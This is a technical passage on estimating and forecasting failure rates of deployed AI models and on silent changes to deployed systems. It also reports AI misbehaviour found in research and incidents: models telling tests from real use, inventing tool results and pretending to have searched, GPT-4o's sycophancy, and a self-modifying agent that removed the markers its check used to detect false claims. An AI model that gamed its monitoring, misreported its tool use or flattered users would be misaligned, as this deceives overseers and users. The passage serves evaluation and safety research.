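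Li and colleagues suggest that the models adapt, but selection alone could produce the lower hazard. A conversation that has survived several abrupt changes has passed a harder test than one that has survived mild challenges, so it is more likely to involve a question the model knows well. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the same question many times, assign abrupt or mild challenges at random, and then give every conversation the same final challenge. They would have to include in the analysis the conversations that had already failed.

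Users who often see failures may stop using a product, which lowers its overall failure rate even if the system has not changed. Suppose 900 users see a failure in 1 per cent of their conversations, 100 users see one in 20 per cent, and all use the product equally. The overall rate is 2.9 per cent. If the 100 leave, it falls to 1 per cent, which a developer could mistake for reliability growth. Following the same users over time would show the difference.

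### Copies of one model

Copies of a model do not fail independently, so a thousand copies give less information about the failure rate than a thousand independent units would. Suppose each copy handles one request in the same hour and any two outcomes have a correlation ρ of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51, so the effective sample size is 1,000/51, or about 20. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20.

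Correlation between copies also makes failures arrive in bursts. If 1,000 copies each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given hour, the average is ten failures an hour. The standard deviation is about 3 if the copies are independent, but about 22 if ρ = 0.05. Many hours would then have few failures and occasional hours would have dozens, a pattern called overdispersion that common-cause failures produce.

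A thousand copies of one version, all with the same weights, give a thousand independent trials of it if each copy gets its own request, drawn at random from real use. Failures become correlated when copies share conditions such as similar requests, a broken tool, a faulty update or a date that triggers a bug. A test confined to one hour samples only one set of these conditions, however many copies take part. Engineers can therefore learn more by spreading the same number of trials over weeks and customers.

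Zhao tested for such shared conditions by checking whether runs that METR started close together agreed more often than runs started at different times. The estimated extra correlation was −0.04 in one release (95 per cent interval −0.18 to 0.09) and 0.01 in the other (−0.11 to 0.12). Both results are consistent with no extra correlation, but also with a correlation of 0.05, at which a thousand copies would provide only as much information as about 20 independent ones.

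Different models share errors too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were correlated across models, and that the patterns were distinctive enough to group the models by their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using public results from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. The errors were substantially correlated, and more strongly among more accurate models.

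This agreement rate can't serve as ρ in the design effect, because it measures how often models choose the same wrong answer, not how often they fail together. It does matter when one model checks another, because an error they share gets through. Models sold under different brand names may not fail independently, so an operator who buys a second model as a check should measure how often it catches the first model's actual mistakes.

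### The unknown mix of tasks in use

The result of repeated trials, like a benchmark score, depends on the mix of tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines reliability relative to an *operational profile*, which is how likely each task is to arise. Rabanser and colleagues consider this profile open-ended for agents, which may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance.

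On the 507 business tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded every time on 44 and failed every time on 77. A customer's failure rate could therefore be anywhere from low to nearly 100 per cent, depending on which tasks their work resembled. Even for one of the 44 tasks, 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Pan and colleagues note that the choice of tasks can also change which agent performs better.

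Interpreting all-of-k success requires field data on how often users repeat a task. For a company that runs the same 50 reports every night, this measure is close to what matters. For a user who asks a different question each time, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8 for both the uniform and the all-or-nothing agent.

Repeated trials restart the agent in the same clean state before each run, so they miss failures that build up through its memory or its earlier changes to files and accounts. An operator could make trials more realistic by drawing real requests at random from its log and running each one several times in a copy of its systems. The operator would then know how common each kind of request was, but the copy cannot reproduce how customers would have reacted to each outcome.

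## Predicting the failure rate of a model before release

Replaying logged requests can also help predict a model's failures before release. OpenAI gives a new model conversations that people had with an older one, counts the failures in the new model's replies, and compares the predicted failure rate with the actual rate after release. This works for failures common enough to appear in a sample of perhaps 200,000 conversations. Researchers estimate the rates of rarer failures from the riskiest requests or from a copy of the model deliberately made worse.

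### Old conversations, new replies

Williams and colleagues call OpenAI's method *deployment simulation*. They pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the older model and keep each conversation only up to that message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each kind on the final list, a grader with fixed instructions labels the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies.

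The simulation replaces only one reply per conversation. In real use, the new model would have written the earlier replies too, and users might have responded differently. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns but found no meaningful improvement.

Simulated conversations improve on ordinary tests by giving the model fewer clues that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed at least 98.9 per cent of runs from each group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. It classed a similar share of simulated conversations as tests.

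In the main trial, GPT-5.4 Thinking answered conversations from its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were released. The whole study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. On 20 April, after release, they replaced these with their main forecasts, which used an improved simulation. They first looked at the real failure rates the next day.

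### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used *challenging prompts*, real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. For the other, they assumed the new model would fail as often as the old one.

The simulation could be compared with challenging prompts in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent), and challenging prompts did so in seven (54 per cent). Over all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and challenging prompts in 16.

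The gap between 92 and 54 per cent comes from five cases. Three concern extremist content, where no model failed on any challenging prompt, so the prompts could not predict a direction. Without extremist content, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts were right in seven.

Forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of failure type and release. Much of that agreement exists because some failures are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both.

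| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encourages harmful emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presents as true something its reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

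The method did best in the first row, where the failure rate tripled and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. In the last row, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose to 21 times the predicted rate.

Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. For K failures in N replies and a forecast rate p, they scored each forecast by

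−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)],

which is lower the more probable the forecast made the observed count. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure but a slightly worse average. If neither method had an advantage, an average at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66 per cent of the time. The hypothesis therefore has no support, and the original March forecasts did no better.

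The simulation came closer to the actual rate than the assumption of no change did in 8 of the 11 cases where a failure's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 other cases. A developer does not know before release which rates will change that much, so it cannot choose the better method for each failure.

The results gave more support to a second hypothesis, that the simulation would give more accurate rates than challenging prompts would. The simulation scored better on six of nine kinds of failure (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcome, so they do not treat this result as confirmation.

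The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has one success, the calculator trick, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. A later simulation of that release showed that the audit would have found the trick in advance. Because the trick is only one failure, and a fairly common one, this result is little evidence of how many others the audit would catch.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because the conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by having GPT-5.4 also answer conversations drawn from its own period of use. The overall error is then a product of two ratios:

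forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate).

The ratio of the forecast to the simulated rate on new conversations measures the effect of changed traffic. The ratio of that simulated rate to the real rate measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces the product. Suppose the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the simulated rate on new conversations is 8 and the real rate is 20. Using old conversations makes the forecast too high by a factor of 1.25, and the simulation makes it too low by a factor of 2.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is half the real rate.

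The largest errors for GPT-5.4, including the one for the calculator trick, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was a difference between the software that generated their replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. Changes in traffic contributed less, but failure rates also vary within a single release, so the researchers suggest using the most recent conversations.

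Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files, databases and websites. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to supply the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated continuation of each session. At first the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in only 11.6 per cent of comparisons. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing, when the tool simulator had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. But the tool simulator also ran on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed flaws that another model or a person would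 notice.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company now uses these simulations in its safety reviews to complement targeted tests and attempts to provoke failures.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can run the simulation on WildChat conversations, although the forecasts are less accurate than those from OpenAI's own logs. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 WildChat conversations. The forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher failure rate in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

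Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which graders need to recognise some kinds of deception. Hiding the reasoning from graders raised the average error for such failures from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' because its data came from ChatGPT users. Nobody has yet shown that such public data can predict the failures of agents.

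### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small sample of requests by sending each one to the model many times. A model may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. The request's *elicitation probability*, p, is the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

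The average of p over all requests is the failure probability per demand. Jones and colleagues mainly forecast the highest p among n requests, which indicates how likely the most dangerous request is to succeed. They convert each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions ln S is nearly a straight line in ψ at the highest scores:

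ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

About one request in n exceeds the expected highest score, so S is 1/n there. Solving for that score gives

ψ = −(ln n + b) / a.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line to a larger n. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 requests, the riskiest has p = 0.001 and the tenth riskiest has p = 0.0001. The tenth riskiest of 1,000 requests is roughly as risky as the riskiest of 100, so the highest p rises from about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ as the volume grows from 100 to 1,000 requests. The exponent shrinks to three quarters of its size, and the straight line implies the same ratio for each further tenfold increase in volume.

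| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability, as a power of ten | In per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−4 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10^−3 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.25 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.69 | 2 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models, using up to 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In one test they measured the probability that each request would make the model produce one exact harmful sentence. Forecasts of the highest of these probabilities had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 250, for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

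Larger samples made the forecasts more accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. But in a similar test with 1,000 requests, the average error was still 1.2 powers of ten, so a few forecasts must have been wrong by factors in the hundreds.

Errors were much smaller, averaging a factor of about 1.5, in a more realistic test in which the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. They also forecast the highest probability, under any system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), that a model would choose a power-seeking or similar action in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no system prompt in the sample had pushed that probability above 50 per cent, which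 is when a developer most needs a forecast.

The method assumes that the line stays straight as far as the forecast extends, which is one of two assumptions set out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). In one of the paper's examples, which uses natural prompts, the highest scores after release lay above the line, so the forecast was too low. A developer could try to estimate the shape of the tail instead of assuming it, but *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that such estimates are unreliable.

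The second assumption is that the sample contains the riskiest kinds of request. If one request in 10,000 uses a particularly effective trick, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a request. If the sample does not include one, the line describes only requests without the trick, but a deployment with 100,000 requests will include about ten that use it.

### Making a rare failure common

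Other methods estimate how often a model fails on a single prompt by first making the failure more common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the unsafe one. They report that this method, called *importance sampling*, can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures.

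Researchers can also search for inputs that trigger a rare output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) found that, in small language models, importance sampling over inputs was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal scores, and that both were more accurate than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, the search often finds no triggering input and the estimate falls to zero. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the unaltered model and spends more of the budget on partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

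A developer often has two versions of a model, one from before some safety training and one from after it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the difference between them. Let M be the earlier version and N the later, safer one. At each step of an answer, each version gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability. ALE combines them as

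ln p_α = ln p_M + α × (ln p_M − ln p_N) − ln Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the safer version and 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values push the model further in the unsafe direction, so failures become common enough to count.

The logarithm of the failure rate often rises in a nearly straight line with α, then flattens as most answers fail. Reichherzer and colleagues want to measure the failure rate at α*, a point near the top of the straight part. They find α* by calculating how far the model's output has moved from M's, which they can do without judging any answers.

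They then sample 1,024 answers at α* and label each as a failure or not. The share that fail is P*. For every failing answer, the token probabilities also show how fast the logarithm of its own probability rises with α. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the average of these individual slopes, s, estimates the slope of the log failure rate. The estimate for the safer version is

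P(−1) = P* × e^(−(α* + 1) × s).

In one of their cases, a small open model called Qwen3-8B writes a function that converts a file from one format to another, and fails if the code works but does not pass a security test. M and N are two stages of the same safety training. At α* = 0.61, 90 of 1,024 answers failed, so P* is 0.088. The published results imply a slope of about 4.3, which gives

P(−1) = 0.088 × e^(−1.61 × 4.3) ≈ 0.00009,

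or about 9 failures per 100,000 answers. When Reichherzer and colleagues counted directly, they found 5 in 50,000, or 10 per 100,000.

Some of that accuracy may be luck. None of the five failing programs in the direct count appeared among the failures of the worsened model. When N was a version from one training step later, the estimate was about an eighth of the direct count.

In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. The same samples also provide an importance-sampling estimate, which was usually accurate when the worsened model reproduced the real model's failures. When it did not, the estimate could be 77 times too low or 11 times too high.

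The tests cover only failure rates that Reichherzer and colleagues could check by finding at least five failures directly. In another case, most answers failed at α*, and ALE would have overestimated one rate by a factor of 71. The researchers then added a rule that ALE gives no estimate in such cases. All the tests used Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code. To use ALE, an outside auditor would need the token probabilities of both versions.

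ALE and the method of Angell and colleagues can show that a model fails on a given prompt once in 10,000 attempts. To turn such results into a failure rate for a product, a developer must also know how often users send each kind of prompt.

### Uses that the old traffic lacks

All these forecasts depend on the requests in the sample, but a new model's abilities or tools can change what people ask for. Suppose a simulation correctly forecasts 5 failures per 100,000 requests of the kinds the old model received. The new model can also work alone for hours, and 2 per cent of its requests are long tasks that nobody gave the old one. If 1 per cent of those tasks fail, they add 20 failures per 100,000 requests, and the overall rate is about five times the forecast.

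Williams and colleagues studied successive models of one series, and they warn that their results do not show that the method can handle a sudden jump in abilities. Jones and colleagues did not test changes in the kinds of request, and they note that attackers adapt their requests to the model they are attacking.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who tried a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited use.

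Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during release, using the highest elicitation probability among the requests received so far. A developer could then widen access in stages and use the traffic from each stage to forecast the failure rate in the next. This would help if early users resembled later ones, but a small group of invited testers may never send the requests that attackers or inexperienced users will.

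## How measured rates moved when deployed systems changed

A failure rate forecast before release, or measured soon after it, is useful later only if the failure process stays roughly the same. Williams and colleagues checked this in ChatGPT's logs. For each kind of failure, they compared the rate's variation within a release with its change between adjacent releases. The median variation within a release was larger than the median change between releases. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between releases were larger, so the largest jumps came with new models.

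The published rates for disallowed content show how far a change of model can move a failure rate.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

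Across nine kinds of disallowed content and three model changes, the measured rate changed by a median factor of 1.5. The rate of hateful content tripled, halved and then doubled. It averaged about 27 per 100,000 over the four releases, but no single release had a rate close to that.

The variation within a release is harder to interpret because OpenAI updated its system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in service. Each change created a new version, so some of this variation is between versions, and the comparison does not show that an unchanged system drifts this much. To find that out, OpenAI would have to date every adjustment and look at the weeks in which it made none.

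Chance also makes weekly rates vary. Suppose OpenAI samples 100,000 replies a week and a failure has a constant rate of 5 per 100,000. Counts of three in one week and eight in another would not be surprising, although they differ by a factor of 2.7. A rate for a whole release is based on more replies, so it varies less by chance, which biases the comparison towards finding more variation within releases. Williams and colleagues left out weeks with unusually small samples, but that only partly solves the problem.

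Whatever causes a rate to change, it should be reported with a date as well as a model name. The GPT-5.4 figures come from the second and third weeks after release and may not apply to later weeks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By April 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. It released another on 24 and 25 April. The updated model was *sycophantic*: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

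OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

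OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A log of "GPT-4o" from that week contains outputs from the old model, the update, the update with a new prompt, and the old model again. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so a customer would not have known where to divide the log.

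OpenAI published no rate of sycophantic replies, but a hypothetical example shows how a monthly average could hide a bad version. Suppose 1 per cent of replies are normally sycophantic, but 5 per cent were during the four worst days of April. With equal traffic every day, the rate for the month would be about 1.5 per cent. That is only half again the normal rate, although the bad version's rate was five times the normal one. Users' average rating might even have improved. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

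### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

A service can also get worse while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that run Claude.

The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic began rolling out a fix on 4 September.

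The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third appeared in late August, when engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a fault that sometimes discarded the most probable next token. They thought they had fixed the cause, but removing the workaround exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next.

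Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not investigate until late in the month. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and deployed a fix for each. Its tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

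The first fault affected few requests, which helps to explain the delay. Suppose that a correctly routed request fails 5 per cent of the time and a misrouted one 20 per cent. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 5 to 5.12 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change, Anthropic would have needed to grade about 500,000 replies from before the fault and as many from after it began. Even in the worst hour, the overall rate would have been only 7.4 per cent.

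Some users had a much higher failure rate that month than the average, because once the system had sent a conversation to the wrong server, it tended to send the follow-up requests there too. In this example, those users would have had four times the normal failure rate. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of requests to the same model, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 per cent. For several weeks, at least two versions of "Claude Sonnet 4" were running side by side, and a customer's failure rate depended partly on where they had bought access.

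### Coding agents that seemed to get worse

The quality of Claude Code declined again in the spring of 2026, this time because of changes to the product around the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. Anthropic lowered the default *reasoning effort*, the amount of thinking the model does before it answers, because long waits made the program appear frozen. It also tried to speed up sessions that users resumed after an hour's break. The program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning again at every later turn. The third change was an instruction to the model to keep its text short.

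| Period in 2026 | Changes in force |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower reasoning effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | Lower reasoning effort and lost reasoning |
| 7 to 9 April | Lost reasoning |
| 10 to 15 April | None of the three |
| 16 to 19 April | Instruction to keep text short |

An average for March and April would mix these four altered configurations with the normal one and would also include a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions each change affected, so outsiders can't calculate how far the average moved.

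The first change was also a deliberate trade of quality for speed, which Anthropic explained to users inside the product. Whether it raised the failure rate depends on whether a slow answer counts as a failure. The bug was plainly a fault, but it got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, which made it hard to reproduce. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of testing. A 3 per cent drop appeared in one evaluation only after the complaints, when Anthropic ran a broader set.

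Complaints that a system is getting worse may have several causes. In the autumn of 2025, users reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation that found several small problems but no large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made the model change language in the middle of an answer had affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. People were also using the agent in more complicated ways, with more external tools. A rising failure rate may therefore come partly from harder tasks, and complaints can rise just because more people use the product.

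### Earlier studies of changing and ageing models

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The paper's first draft reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor objected that every number in that test was prime. A model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would fall from a nearly perfect score to nearly zero without losing any ability. A later draft of the study added composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84 to 51 per cent. The share of programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52 to 10 per cent, partly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks.

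The objection is right about capability, since code inside formatting marks can still be good, but it matters less for a failure rate in use. A company whose software ran GPT-4's output directly would have had more failures in June and had to change its own program to fix them.

Models can also get worse when nobody alters them. In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of prediction model on 32 datasets from fields such as healthcare, transport and finance, then tested each unchanged model on later data. Quality declined in 91 per cent of cases. That figure does not measure the size of the declines, and it comes from replaying historical records with models far simpler than a chat assistant. The result is still a reason to expect a measured failure rate to become outdated even when the provider can prove that it has changed nothing.

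### Detecting silent changes from outside

A customer who reaches a model through an API, the interface that lets one program call another, can test for changes without the provider's help. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap method, in which the customer sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which carry much more information than the token itself.

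These values fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, because other requests and different hardware affect the calculation. The method therefore repeats the request several times in each of two periods and averages the log probability of each token. The test statistic is

S = the average over tokens of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|.

To judge whether S is large, the method shuffles the responses between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an S at least as large as the original. If that rarely happens, something has changed between the periods.

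Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. It distinguished altered copies from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a test based on 100 algebra questions and 0.67 for one that compares longer answers. The method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

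They then followed 189 real API endpoints (each one model at one provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints, 15 per cent of those followed. The rate varied between providers, from 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks to 0.8 at Chutes, although these figures are based on only nine and eleven changes respectively.

A detected change may not affect the failure rate. New hardware can shift the probabilities slightly without making the answers worse, so an alarm is a reason to measure the failure rate again. The method also misses some changes that matter. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, an hourly check would reach one of the wrong servers about once in five days, too rarely to shift the average. An API monitor would also have missed the three changes in the spring of 2026, because they were all in Claude Code and did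 not affect the API.

Another limit is that only 23 per cent of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. *You've Changed* (2025) instead applies a statistical test to samples of generated text, which any customer can collect. The test can also detect when the proportions in a mixture of models change, which is closer to the misrouting problem. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also approaches the problem as an ordinary user would, and focuses on reducing the cost of repeated checks.

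Tracking accuracy alone can miss a change in behaviour. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the variety of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Whether that drop is a failure depends on the product. It would hardly matter for a program that sorts invoices, but it could ruin one that suggests names or advertisements.

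### One update for a whole fleet

Robotaxis also depend on shared software. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car slowed for a flooded section of road but did not stop. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles, an estimated 100 per cent of which had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). In a recall for a bad batch of brake parts, the share might be a few per cent. Here every car ran the faulty software and would have been at risk on a flooded fast road, though very few ever encountered one.

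Waymo had also sent an interim update to every car by the end of that day. In an ordinary recall, owners bring their cars in over many months, so an analyst can compare repaired cars with unrepaired ones. When a whole fleet changes at once, the analyst can only compare it with the days before, when the weather and traffic may have been different. The update also tightened the cars' weather restrictions and changed their maps, so fewer incidents afterwards could mean that the cars encountered fewer floods rather than that they recognised floods better.

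Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that in June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 incidents in which they drove into closed freeway construction zones, and kept them off freeways while it worked on a repair. By October its cars were on freeways again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo again took its cars off freeways and recalled what appears to be its entire fleet of 4,488. The June repair may have failed, or a different fault may have caused similar mistakes.

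None of the 11 autumn incidents involved a collision or injury, so they would not have changed Waymo's crash rate. Calculating a rate for this failure would require the number of freeway miles driven or, better, the number of closed lanes the cars encountered. Taking the cars off freeways reduces the number of these failures to zero because the cars no longer drive there, but it does not change the rate at which they fail on freeways.

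The incidents also came in a cluster. If they occurred independently at the rate of the first 37 days, a day with three or more would come about once in 700 days. Rivers describes three taxis entering one active construction zone around that time, which suggests a common-cause failure.

### Systems that remember or rewrite themselves

There is much less evidence on systems that change through use. The closest field measurement concerns memory within one session. When a conversation with Codex grows too long, the program replaces it with a summary and continues. Tibo reports that tests confirmed that performance declined with each additional summary in a session, and that the share of sessions with summaries was rising.

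Together these two trends can raise the average failure rate of an unchanged model, just as a growing share of hard requests does. OpenAI published neither the failure rates nor the share of sessions with summaries, so outsiders can't calculate the size of the effect. OpenAI has since changed the program to avoid summarizing summaries.

There is even less evidence on memories that last from one conversation to the next. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reports that stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that they did so generally. An operator could measure the effect by answering a random sample of requests twice, once with the user's memories and once without, and grading both replies. Repeating this for users with one month and one year of memories would show whether the difference grows.

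Measurements of agents that rewrite their own code appear to come only from laboratories. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent modify itself over 80 rounds and tested the new versions on a benchmark of software repairs. The best version solved 50 per cent of the tasks, up from 20 per cent for the original. These success rates come from a fixed set of tasks in a closed environment, so they are weak evidence of how often such an agent would fail for customers.

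In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools it had not used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers their check used to detect false claims. If a deployed agent did the same to its operator's monitoring, the measured failure rate would fall to zero while the failures continued.

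## When evidence from an old version still counts

An operator that updates its system has to decide how much of the old version's record applies to the new one. It can hardly measure rare failures if it discards the record, but keeping the whole record means assuming that the update changed nothing important.

### Too little driving per version

Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 4 million miles a week and its operator updates the software every six weeks, so each version drives 24 million miles. Waymo's cars have had three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles. At that rate, each version would average 0.27 such crashes, and about three versions in four would have none.

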